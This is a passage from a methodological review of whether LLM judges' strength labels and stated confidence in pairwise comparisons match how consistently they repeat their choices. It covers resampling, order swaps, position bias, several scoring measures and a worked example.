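Averaging those final probabilities over 20 answers would work, but it would be barely more precise than counting the 20 verdicts, because in this example 96% of the variance comes from which line of reasoning the model writes and only 4% from sampling the final token. But for a model that answers with only a letter, one request in each order can replace hundreds of samples.

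Asking a reasoning model for only a letter would take less compute, but it might measure a different choice, since label-only verdicts were steadier than explained ones in Yorke's reruns. A teacher who reads explained verdicts needs to know how often the model gives each verdict when it explains itself, and the only way to find out is to run it that way many times.

### How much choices vary

Li and colleagues tested resampling, rephrasing and order swaps on the same judges. They repeated 48 requests twice each, and sent each of the 48 once with a reworded version of the judging instructions. They also swapped the order in all 1,850 of their preference pairs, of which 1,500 came from RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly easier comparisons, and 350 from JudgeBench. These are the results for some of the judges, with unusable answers left out:

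| Judge | Changed on identical repeat | Changed after rewording | Changed after swap, RewardBench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0 of 48 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 96 | 0 of 48 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 96 | 1 of 48 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 96 | 1 of 48 | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 96 | 0 of 48 | 2.1% | 12.9% |
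| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 96 | 4 of 48 | 4.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8 of 91 | 4 of 46 | 6.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 96 | 2 of 48 | 8.7% | 28.3% |

The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both released by OpenAI in 2026, hardly changed under any of the three tests. GPT-4.1 mini also gave the same verdict on every repeat, but changed more than a quarter of its JudgeBench verdicts when the order changed. Resampling alone would have made it look as steady as GPT-6 Astra.

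GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on every repeat partly because Li and colleagues ran it at temperature zero. They ran most of the reasoning models at low effort, and no judge wrote out an explanation, so these verdicts may be steadier than the ones users see in a chat. The samples for repeats and rewordings are also small. Zero changes in 48 rewordings is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6%. A third of the 48 requests asked whether evidence supported an answer, which isn't a preference.

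The gap between swaps and repeats was even wider for the image edits. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 10.5% of its decisions when Huang and colleagues repeated the identical request and 60.9% after a swap. The two rates would have been about the same if it had been choosing at random. Qwen3-VL-32B, a related open model, reversed 1.2% and 45.5%, respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the steadiest of the five main judges, kept its verdict after a swap on 89.9% of pairs. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so the reversal rates for identical requests are probably lower than in ordinary use.

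Ayyagari examined this remaining variation by running each comparison 10 times at temperature zero. In the pilots, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of answers from two Gemini models to questions from Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all 10 runs on 76% to 82% of questions, depending on the pilot and the order of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%.

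Ayyagari's "flip rate" is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, not the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. If 10 runs split 8 to 2, 20% of them depart from the most common verdict, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, which gives a flip rate of 36%. On the questions where the judges' verdicts varied at all, the flip rate was between 32% and 39%. This is roughly what 8–2 splits would produce, so many of these choices were unstable but not close to evenly split.

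One of the pilots also reversed the order of the two answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that position bias can't explain the variation in this comparison. That seems right, but position could still have affected individual verdicts even though the flip rates were nearly equal. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of zero in both orders. The unchanged overall winner is better evidence against a position effect, though many individual verdicts could have changed without changing the winner. Ayyagari acknowledges that a position effect might appear between models of more similar quality.

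A model's measured consistency also depends heavily on which pairs it compares, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without a description of those pairs. In Ayyagari's main experiment, each judge compared answers from 10 models with answers from an old version of GPT-4. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate on Arena-Hard fell to 0.13%, about a twentieth of its rate in the pilot. The verdict format also changed after the pilot, but a wider gap in quality between the paired answers probably explains much of the drop.

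Huang and Zhang sampled models at each provider's default temperature. They gave the models 240 short descriptions of everyday actions and collected 21 judgements of whether each action was wrong or acceptable. Depending on the model, all 21 judgements agreed for 175 to 223 of the descriptions (73% to 93%). This shows that high consistency isn't confined to temperature zero. However, the judgements are moral verdicts on single actions, so they are only a related measure of consistency in choices between two options.

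### When nearly every frequency is close to 100%

This much consistency makes stated strength hard to test. Strength labels can track choice frequencies only if the frequencies differ, and in most of these experiments the majority of items showed no variation. For Claude Sonnet 5, at least 4 of the 21 judgements went against the majority on only 10 of 240 descriptions. Even if the model's wording matched its consistency perfectly, 10 cases would be too few to show it convincingly.

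The labels would also look worse than they are. Suppose a model calls one option "slightly better" in 30% of pairs, but its choices vary in only 10% of pairs. Even if all of those variable pairs were labeled "slightly better", the model would still pick the same option every time in two thirds of the pairs with that label. It would seem to be understating its consistency, even if the phrase was only describing how much better the option is, not how often the model would choose it.

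A model can give the same answer in every trial even if its true choice frequency is below 100%. As Huang and Zhang point out, 21 matching answers are compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite answer. Ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 matching answers for each pair. With 10 or 20 trials, frequencies of 90% and 99.9% can look identical, in which case the measured frequencies would not reflect any difference in how strongly the model says it prefers its choice in each pair. Token probabilities can show the difference in frequency, but only when the model answers without reasoning first.

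Researchers can get more variation in a model's choices by choosing closer pairs, as Yagubyan did. They should select the pairs using one set of trials and measure the frequencies with another. Otherwise, some pairs will be selected only because of a few chance reversals and will look closer than they are. Even then, the results will apply only to close pairs, and a teacher's essays may be further apart.

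Presenting the essays in both orders also adds variation, and for models such as GPT-4.1 mini it adds far more than resampling does. But to match these frequencies, a model's wording would have to reflect how easily a change of order could reverse its choice, and a model given the essays in only one order may lack the information to do this.

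## How are the words scored against the frequencies?

After measuring how often the model picks essay A, the teacher has a percentage to compare with the model's phrase. To score the phrase against that percentage, she has to decide how the model should state its strength of preference and what percentage, if any, to assign to its answer. Either decision can change the score considerably, even if the model behaves the same way.

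### Labels, numbers and free text

Fixed labels are the easiest to score because every answer falls into one of a few categories. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer, compare both responses with it, explain its reasoning and finish with one of five labels. In an example from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had each written a folk tune, and the judge called GPT-4's "slightly better" because it had a more traditional structure.

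Some judges use the strong labels more readily than others. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Claude 3 Opus was especially unlikely to call a response "significantly better", and it tended to treat the errors it noticed as minor. The two judges' labels were within one step of each other 80% of the time, but that figure counts "slightly better" from one and "significantly better" from the other as agreement. The percentage that fits "slightly better" for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

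The teacher could instead ask for a number, such as a score from 0 to 100 for each essay, and take the difference. Gondara and colleagues found that this is only somewhat finer than using five labels. They had three openly available models score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85 about 70% of the time.

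Counting distinct scores exaggerates the resolution, since a score used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. A better measure is the effective number of levels:

$$D_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses that receive score $i$. A judge that uses four scores equally often has four effective levels. The 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels by this measure and 9 to 12 by a related one, compared with 3 or 4 for a 1–5 scale. For 40% to 47% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest score, so their score difference would be zero even if the judge preferred one in a direct comparison. The models gave their scores without reasoning and always used the most likely token. Gondara and colleagues note that averaging over token probabilities or repeated samples would give finer scores.

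A model can also state a probability directly. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked judges how confident they were in their verdicts, and also estimated confidence from the share of 10 repeated samples that gave the same verdict. These are close to the two quantities the teacher wants to compare, but the researchers used both to predict whether a verdict was correct or matched human preferences.

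Ordinary advice comes without labels or numbers, so researchers often use a second model to score how confident the text sounds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the *decisiveness* of an assertion as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging only from the response:

$$\text{dec}(A)=\Pr[A\text{ is true}\mid R,Q]$$

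In this formula, $A$ is the assertion, $R$ is the response that contains it and $Q$ is the question.

Yona and colleagues checked their scoring model by inserting phrases such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and comparing the scores with a survey of the probabilities that people attach to such phrases. They concluded that the two generally agreed. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a similar check on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between human ratings and the original method's scores. Their own method raised the correlation to 0.67, which still leaves more than half the variation in human ratings unexplained. Any error in the decisiveness score carries over into the comparison with choice frequency.

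Decisiveness also works poorly for phrases like "slightly better", because it measures stated certainty and largely misses the stated margin. "Essay A is slightly better" has no hedge to make a reader doubt it, so its decisiveness should be close to 1. "I think essay A is much better" would score lower, although it states a larger margin. For preferences, it might be better to ask readers how many times out of 20 they would expect the model to pick A.

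### What percentage is "slightly better"?

Researchers who need to add up graded verdicts give each label a number. In their tournament format, which compares every pair of responses to a prompt, Gondara and colleagues score a verdict $v$ from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better", then convert it to a win probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-v})$. In their other comparison format, they space the same five verdicts evenly between 0 and 1. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that uses a judge to compare hypotheses written by different models, also spaces its labels evenly.

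| Conversion | Much or significantly better | Slightly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament formula | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Even spacing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

These figures are all conventions, not measured choice frequencies. A choice frequency of 1.00 would mean that a judge never reverses a verdict of "significantly better". The conversions may still work well for ranking models, because a ranking built from thousands of comparisons might hardly change if "slightly better" counted as 0.65 instead of 0.73.

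Some evidence suggests that graded preferences contain information worth keeping. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares three ways of counting preference scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.51 counts as a full win under the first method, a tie under the second and 0.51 of a win under the third. The third method, which keeps the strength of each preference, produced the most accurate rankings of models. This doesn't show, however, that a judge with a score of 0.6 would pick the same response 60% of the time.

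Labels can also reflect the order of the options. Gondara and colleagues separate the two influences by asking for a verdict in both orders. If $v_1$ is the verdict in favor of the first position when essay A comes first, and $v_2$ is the verdict in favor of the first position when essay B comes first, then

$$q=\frac{v_1-v_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

where $q$ is the preference for essay A and $b$ is the bias toward the first position. Suppose the model calls A "much better" when A comes first ($v_1=2$) and calls the essays a tie when B comes first ($v_2=0$). Both $q$ and $b$ are then 1, which means that the model slightly prefers A and also slightly favors whichever essay comes first. A teacher who asked only once would see either "much better" or a tie.

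The average bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, so both favored the second position. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano it was +0.89, almost a full label in favor of the first. Gondara and colleagues also had each model compare each of 4,000 responses with itself. DeepSeek and Qwen correctly called a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42% of the time. When Nemotron labels a response "slightly better", the label may mostly reflect that the response came first.

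Averaging the labels over both orders removes much of this bias. The correction is imperfect because it treats the steps between labels as equal and no verdict can go beyond "much better". It also doesn't help someone who sees only one answer.

### The reader's meaning and the model's own

Researchers can avoid an arbitrary conversion either by interpreting the words as a typical reader would or by finding out what the words mean when this model uses them.

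Yona and colleagues took the reader's side. For each assertion in a model's answer, they compared its decisiveness with the model's *intrinsic confidence*, which is the share of resampled answers that don't contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_i]$$

Here $A_1,\ldots,A_k$ are the assertions in $k$ further answers to the same question, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when there is a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Yona and colleagues used 20 further answers. The *faithfulness* of a response with $N$ assertions is one minus the average gap:

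$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n)-\text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Suppose a model says someone was "probably" born in 1961, and readers take "probably" to mean a probability of 0.75. If 9 of 20 further answers give a different year, the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.55 and the faithfulness of its answer is 0.80.

For essays, intrinsic confidence is the share of further trials in which the model doesn't pick the other essay. Researchers need a rule for ties, since it isn't obvious whether "they are equally good" contradicts "A is slightly better". Faithfulness doesn't show whether a model sounds too sure or not sure enough. A model that sounds 60% sure and picks A 95% of the time scores 0.65, and so does a model that sounds 95% sure and picks A 60% of the time, although the second would mislead the teacher more seriously.

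A simple average of faithfulness depends heavily on which questions the model gets. If it almost always repeats its answers, it can score well by always sounding certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin and give every bin equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG:

$$\text{cMFG}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim U[0,1]}\big[F\mid\text{conf}=v\big]$$

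The level of intrinsic confidence, $v$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that always sounds completely certain has a faithfulness of $v$ at each level, so its cMFG is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use this score as their baseline and say that a random level of decisiveness gives the same result. That's true if the model switches at random between sounding fully certain and not at all certain, but if its decisiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is 0.67.

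A model that always sounds exactly half sure does even better. Its average distance from the true confidence is 0.25, which gives it a cMFG of 0.75. That is higher than any score Yona and colleagues reported, even though the model sounds equally sure of its stable and unstable answers. A cMFG above 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's words follow its consistency. Liu and colleagues sensibly also report a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

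The baseline also changes when there are only two options, because the option a model picks more often has a frequency of at least 50%. If those frequencies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.75, and one that always sounds 75% sure scores 0.875. In practice most frequencies are close to 100%, so the lower bins might contain only a few pairs of essays but would count as much as bins with many pairs.

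Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tried to find out what the words mean when a model uses them. A model might use "perhaps" when it is far more consistent than a reader would expect. If it always did so at about the same level of consistency, someone who knew its habits could still interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan define the *marker internal confidence* of a phrase $E$ as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

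$$\text{MIC}_E=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E\in s}\text{conf}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain the phrase. They calculated the average separately for each model and task, using only phrases that appeared at least 10 times, and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category. They then checked whether a phrase's average from one set of questions matched the model's confidence when it used the same phrase on new questions, some of them from other tasks. The match was worse on other tasks.

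The same idea works for choices. For each strength label $L$, the researcher calculates the average choice frequency:

$$\bar f_L=\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i\in L}f_i$$

The number of statements with that label is $n_L$, and $f_i$ is the share of new trials in which the model picks the option described as better in statement $i$. No conversion is necessary. If the average for "slightly better" is 93% and this holds for new pairs of essays, the teacher can read the phrase as "about 93%" when this model uses it.

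The spread within each label matters too. If a label averages 93%, the model might pick the named essay about 93% of the time in every pair, or it might pick it every time in 86% of the pairs and half the time in the rest. In the second case the average describes none of the pairs, and the teacher can't tell from the label whether the model would pick the named essay in her pair every time or only half the time.

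### A worked example

In this invented example, a model compares 100 pairs of essays. It calls 20 pairs a "toss-up", says that one essay is "slightly better" in 40 and "clearly better" in the other 40. Readers take these labels to mean that the model would choose the same essay 50%, 60% and 90% of the time. "Toss-up" doesn't name a better essay, so for those pairs the researcher forces the model to choose and measures how often it picks the essay it tends to favor.

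| Label | Pairs | Readers expect | Measured frequency | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 20 | 50% | 85% | 0.35 | 0.070 |
| Slightly better | 40 | 60% | 93% | 0.33 | 0.132 |
| Clearly better | 40 | 90% | 98% | 0.08 | 0.032 |

The last column adds up to 0.234. On average, the frequencies are 23.4 percentage points away from what readers expect. In symbols, with $r_L$ for the percentage that readers attach to label $L$ and $n$ for the total number of pairs, the weighted gap is

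$$\sum_L\frac{n_L}{n}\left|\bar f_L-r_L\right|$$

The score is a version of expected calibration error, which Radharapu and colleagues use to compare confidence with accuracy. Here, choice frequency replaces accuracy.

The model has perfect rank agreement, because stronger labels go with higher frequencies. Its calibration is poor, because in every row it makes the same choice more often than its label implies, and rank agreement doesn't measure that gap.

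The gap of 0.234 also depends on the percentages chosen for the labels. The same choices give a gap of 0.19 with the tournament formula's 50%, 73% and 88%, and 0.15 with evenly spaced values of 50%, 75% and 100%, even though the model is no better calibrated. A study that reports only the gap should at least say where its percentages came from, and ideally they should come from asking readers.

If the percentages come from the model's own usage, "toss-up" means 85% and the gap is zero by definition, so the researcher has to test the percentages on new pairs. Even if they are accurate there, the labels range only from 85% to 98%, so they don't separate stable choices from unstable ones very well.

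Expected calibration error has another weakness when confidence is numerical, because the researcher has to group the numbers into bins and the result depends on how wide the bins are. Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To calculate it, the researcher sorts the cases by stated confidence, adds up the differences between outcome and confidence one by one, and takes the distance between the highest and lowest running totals. Without extra weights, it would also be 0.234 in this example, because all three gaps are in the same direction. If some labels overstated the model's consistency and others understated it, the differences would partly cancel and the Kuiper statistic would be smaller than the weighted gap.

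Even the perfect rank order is fairly weak evidence, because three averages fall into the right order by chance one time in six. If the frequencies of individual "toss-up" pairs vary with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the average of 20 pairs has a standard error of 4 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 77% to 93%. To narrow that range, the researcher needs more pairs, since more trials of the same pairs would help only a little.

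A rank correlation across individual pairs uses more of the data, but the labels produce many ties, and different correlations treat ties differently. Suppose three pairs have frequencies of 98%, 93% and 85%, and the model says "clearly better" for the first two and "slightly better" for the third. Of the three possible comparisons between pairs, the labels put two in the right order and leave one tied. Kendall's $\tau_a$ gives 2/3, while $\tau_b$ gives 0.82 because it partly discounts ties. Gondara and colleagues found that $\tau_b$ could make an accept-or-reject verdict look like the best scoring format, even though that format distinguished the fewest responses. The same mistake is possible when comparing a three-label scale with a five-label one.

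### Which option to count, and in which trials

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of trials in which the model picked its most common choice. With few trials, this share tends to be too high. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two essays, 5 trials must still split at least 3 to 2, and the more common choice gets 69% of the picks on average. With 20 trials, it gets 59%.

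The error is largest for the closest pairs. With 5 trials, true frequencies of 50%, 60% and 90% are measured, on average, as about 69%, 70% and 90%. "Toss-up" and "slightly better" would then have almost the same measured frequency, even for a model that used both labels perfectly. On the 100 pairs in the worked example, this perfect model would appear to have a weighted gap of about 0.08.

The solution is to count how often the model picks the option named in its statement, using new trials. If the model says that essay A is slightly better but picks each essay half the time, A's frequency in the new trials will average 50%, however few trials there are. For "toss-up", which names neither essay, the researcher can use one set of trials to find the favored essay and another to measure its frequency. The first set shouldn't be too small, because if the model picks one essay 60% of the time,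 5 trials will identify the wrong favorite about a third of the time, and the average measured frequency will drop to 54%.

Even with new trials, calculating a gap for each pair before averaging, as the faithfulness score does for each assertion, can overstate miscalibration. A model that says "60%" and has a 60% chance of picking the option will show an average gap of about 9 percentage points with 20 trials, because chance moves the count up or down and the absolute value counts both as positive gaps. Averaging the frequencies within each label first removes most of this noise, but it also lets overstatement on one pair cancel understatement on another, so it's useful to report both measures.

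Labels also vary between trials. Li, Chiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo's judgements changed slightly even at temperature zero, although one model's overall win rate stayed between 22.75% and 23.05% in three runs. An average can stay steady even when many individual labels change.

Suppose a model compares essays A and B in 20 trials and says "A is slightly better" 11 times, "A is clearly better" 6 times and "B is slightly better" 3 times. The model picked A in 85% of trials. A researcher who kept only the most common label would record "slightly better" with a frequency of 85%. But 3 of the 14 "slightly better" statements named B, which the model picked in only 15% of trials. If the researcher instead scores each statement by how often the model picked the essay it names, "slightly better" averages 70% for this pair and "clearly better" averages 85%.

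Scoring each statement is closer to the teacher's situation, because she sees one answer and doesn't know whether it's the usual one. If a model picks A with probability $p$, the chance that two answers name the same essay is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If a model picks A 90% of the time, two independent answers will agree 82% of the time, or a flip rate of 18% by Ayyagari's measure. A study should report whether its percentages are for how often the model picks its favored option or how often a second answer agrees with the first, since a label could be well calibrated for one but not the other.

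### Confident reversals

Two pairs of essays can have the same choice frequency but very different labels. On the first pair, the model outputs "A is slightly better" 12 times and "B is slightly better" 8 times. On the second, it outputs "A is clearly better" 12 times and "B is clearly better" 8 times. The choice frequency of A is 60% for both pairs, but the teacher can tell only from the first pair's labels that the answer might change.

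A *confident reversal* occurs when a model calls A clearly better in one trial and B clearly better in another. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the probabilities of these two verdicts, the chance that two trials form a confident reversal is $2c_Ac_B$. The first pair of essays has no confident reversals, while the second has 96 among the 190 possible pairs of trials, or about 51%.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives a related reason for treating reversals differently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversals are expected on close pairs but are strong evidence of judge error when the utilities are far apart. The usual flip rates count both kinds of reversal equally.

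*Pair Difficulty Matters* takes the distance between options from the formula, whereas a strength label is the model's own description of that distance. A confident reversal could therefore mean either that the options are far apart and the model chose badly, or that they are close and the model was wrong to call either one clearly better. The second explanation matters more for calibration, and it can apply even when there is no correct answer.

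A well-calibrated model can still make a few confident reversals. If it picks A 98% of the time and always labels its choice "clearly better", two trials of the same pair will disagree about 4% of the time. The average for a label can also hide reversals concentrated in a few pairs. In the worked example, "clearly better" had an average frequency of 98%. The model could reach that figure by using the label in every trial, always picking the same essay in 38 of the 40 pairs, and splitting its verdicts 60–40 in the other two. The researcher should therefore list confident reversals pair by pair.

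It also helps to count reversals between identical prompts separately from those that follow an order swap. For a model with a strong position bias, such as Nemotron, nearly all reversals might come from the swap. Gemini 3 Flash may have a similar problem, since it often stated high confidence on pairs where its choice changed with the order. But those confidence figures cover only its first answer for each pair, and a reversal is confident only if both answers are.

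Small samples can miss rare reversals. If a model calls B clearly better in 5% of trials and A clearly better in the rest, 10 trials will include a reversal only 40% of the time. A report of no confident reversals should therefore give the number of trials.

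## Do graded verdicts track how often the model picks the same option?

No published study seems to have compared labels such as "slightly better" with how often the same model repeats the choice. Several experiments come close, but each replaces the labels or the repeat rate with another measure. The most similar compare stated probabilities with reversals after the order of the options is swapped. The next most similar compare a model's separate ratings of two options with its choices between them. Less similar work uses people's ratings to decide which pairs are closely matched. The least similar compares stated probabilities with an outside reference, so it tests correctness.

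Research on "stated" and "revealed" preferences is relevant but may not fill the gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, looks for a correlation between the two in language models. But it leaves out answers of "equal preference" and "depends" because they create too many ties for a ranking, which removes many of the answers that could show how close a choice was.

### Stated probabilities and order swaps

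The probabilities that Li and colleagues collected from their judges express how certain a judge is, but not how much better it rates one option than the other. They also collected only two verdicts per pair, one in each order, which is far too few to estimate how often a judge makes the same choice. Still, the probabilities and verdicts being compared come from the same model judging the same pair.

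For GPT-6 Astra, the paper's error rates imply that the judge gave its choice a probability of at least 90% on roughly 1,600 of the 1,850 pairs. None of those verdicts reversed after the swap, compared with 23 (about 9%) of the other 250 or so. The judge's choices were therefore less consistent when its stated certainty was lower, at least across these two broad groups.

The levels of the probabilities fit the choice frequencies less well. If a model picks an option 90% of the time across both orders, its verdicts in the two orders will disagree at least 18% of the time, and that minimum rises as the frequency approaches 50%. GPT-6 Astra gave all of those 250 choices a probability below 90%, so more than 18% of them should have reversed if the probabilities had matched its choice frequencies. Only about half as many did, so the model was more consistent than its probabilities implied.

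Other judges reversed more often, and some did so after stating high probabilities:

| Judge | Verdicts that reversed | Of these, stated at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 7 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 10 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 28 (32%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 98 (64%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 171 | 17 (10%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 208 | 80 (38%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 230 | 28 (12%) |

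Whether the 98 reversals in the last column show that Gemini 3 Flash is overconfident depends on how often it stated such high probabilities. If it did so on nearly all 1,850 pairs, about 5% of them reversed, which a calibrated model could easily produce. If it did so on only 400 pairs, about 25% reversed, and its probabilities were far too high. A judge that rarely states 90% will also have few confident reversals, however unstable its choices are.

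Answering this question requires the reversal rate at each level of confidence. Li and colleagues report these rates for JEV, a commercial judging service that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. JEV reversed 46% of its verdicts when its probability was below 60%. The rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% over the next three bands, and above 90% only 3 of 1,293 verdicts reversed. Higher probability therefore went with fewer reversals across all five bands. But JEV's probabilities aren't statements in words, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot could describe its own consistency this well.

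In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict from a judge's first answer alone whether its verdict would reverse when the two options swapped places. Four small open models judged 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders. Each model reasoned briefly, stated its confidence from 0 to 100 and then gave a verdict. Depending on the model, 31% to 50% of verdicts reversed after the swap.

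A predictor's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair that reverses above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap between the scores of the two verdict tokens had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.74. Adding the stated confidence, the lengths of the responses and the choice itself raised this by at most 0.033, and lowered it slightly for one model, so stated confidence added little beyond the token scores.

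A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations just before the verdict predicted reversals better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. The activations therefore contained some information about the coming reversal that the models' stated confidence, combined with the other measures, didn't convey. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that asking for confidence before the verdict may have made it less informative, and much larger models may be better at expressing such information.

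*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested seven models on medical questions instead of preferences. The models received evidence in three pieces and reported a confidence between 0 and 1 after each one. The study compared the doubt in the last report (a confidence of 0.9 leaves a doubt of 0.1) with how often the answer changed when the pieces came in a different order. All seven models changed their answers more often than their doubt implied, though the mismatch was smaller in more capable models.

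Part of that mismatch could come from how changes are counted. If a "change" means that two answers differ, a perfectly calibrated model with 10% doubt would still show changes 18% of the time. Even so, the mismatch is in the opposite direction from GPT-6 Astra's, whose less certain verdicts were steadier than its probabilities implied.

### Rating two tasks, then choosing between them

In the experiments on judging, models choose the better response. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, had models choose which task to do. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The tasks ranged from planning a holiday to counting from 1 to 1 billion. In separate conversations, the models were given two tasks and told to select one and carry it out, but the researchers stopped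 the output once the model had chosen. They used 1,500 random pairs and had the models choose twice.

When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. When its pick changed, the two ratings didn't differ significantly. Rank agreement predicts this pattern, which comes from comparing a model's ratings with its own repeated choices.

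A 12-point gap is also larger than the noise in most of the ratings. Each model rated every task twice, and the two ratings differed by about 5 points on average for four of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B they differed by about 16 points, so a 12-point gap is within the noise for that model.

When a model chooses only twice from each pair, a researcher can only sort the pairs into "same" and "different". A model that chooses between two tasks at random will pick the same one twice half the time, so the "same" group includes some pairs where the model has little or no preference. The model also rated each task without seeing the other, so the ratings don't include a direct comparison, such as a judgment that one task is "slightly" preferable.

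In some models, the chance of picking the higher-rated task may rise quite slowly as the gap in ratings grows. Nahum and colleagues used a regression to predict choices from differences in ratings, and report a coefficient above 0.016 in every model. If this is the change in log odds per rating point, as seems likely, a model at that lower limit would pick the higher-rated task 55% of the time when the gap is 12 points and 69% when it is 50 points. Someone who saw ratings of 80 and 30 would probably expect much more than 69%.

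### Separate scores and repeated comparisons

Yagubyan collected many more trials per pair, with 50 comparisons of the two responses and 50 separate scores for each response. Each of the 29 pairs had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and the pairs covered ten kinds of task, including coding, writing and ethics.

The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but few pairs were close to that average. At least half of the 29 pairs had a flip rate of 4% or less with GPT-4o-mini, and at least half had 6% or less with GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge also had 8 pairs above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible only because the judges could also call a tie. On that pair, the most common verdict came up 22 times in 50, so each of the other two came up at least 6 times.

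Yagubyan emphasizes that many pairs with nearly equal scores had unstable verdicts, but the averages imply that many others had stable ones. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points, so the gap on the steadier half of the pairs can't have averaged more than about 0.37 points. On each of those pairs, the model gave the same verdict at least 96% of the time. A teacher who labeled such gaps "slightly better" and took that to mean the verdict was unstable would be wrong about all of those pairs.

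Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses from trial to trial, so the flip rate reflects any position bias as well as variation from resampling.

The runs at temperature zero give some idea of how much the order mattered, because a judge that chose by position would still have reversed itself if the order was random there too. GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell by about four fifths, so most of its variation at temperature 1 probably came from sampling. GPT-4.1-mini's fell by less than half, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical noise on the provider's servers. Position bias seems a more likely cause, since in tests by Li and colleagues, swapping the order changed many of this model's verdicts and repeating the same prompt changed none.

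Yagubyan also uses the flip rate to divide the pairs into easy ones, which average 2.9%, and hard ones, which average 23.6%. Because the pairs were sorted this way, the difference can't show that harder pairs produce less stable verdicts.

The separate scores are a poor substitute for stated strength. They clustered near the top of the scale, averaging 9.3 for one set of responses and 9.4 for the other, which left little room for a gap. A single score also varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the gap between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. That is more than twice the average gap for either judge, so a gap based on one score per response would be mostly noise.

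*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents a set of tests called Sage and measures how often a judge's scores and direct comparisons agree on the winner. The judge scores each response twice, and its verdict counts as consistent if the response with the higher average also wins the direct comparison. The paper suggests that the two disagree because a judge giving a score has to rely on its own poorly calibrated scale, whereas a comparison gives it something concrete to measure against.

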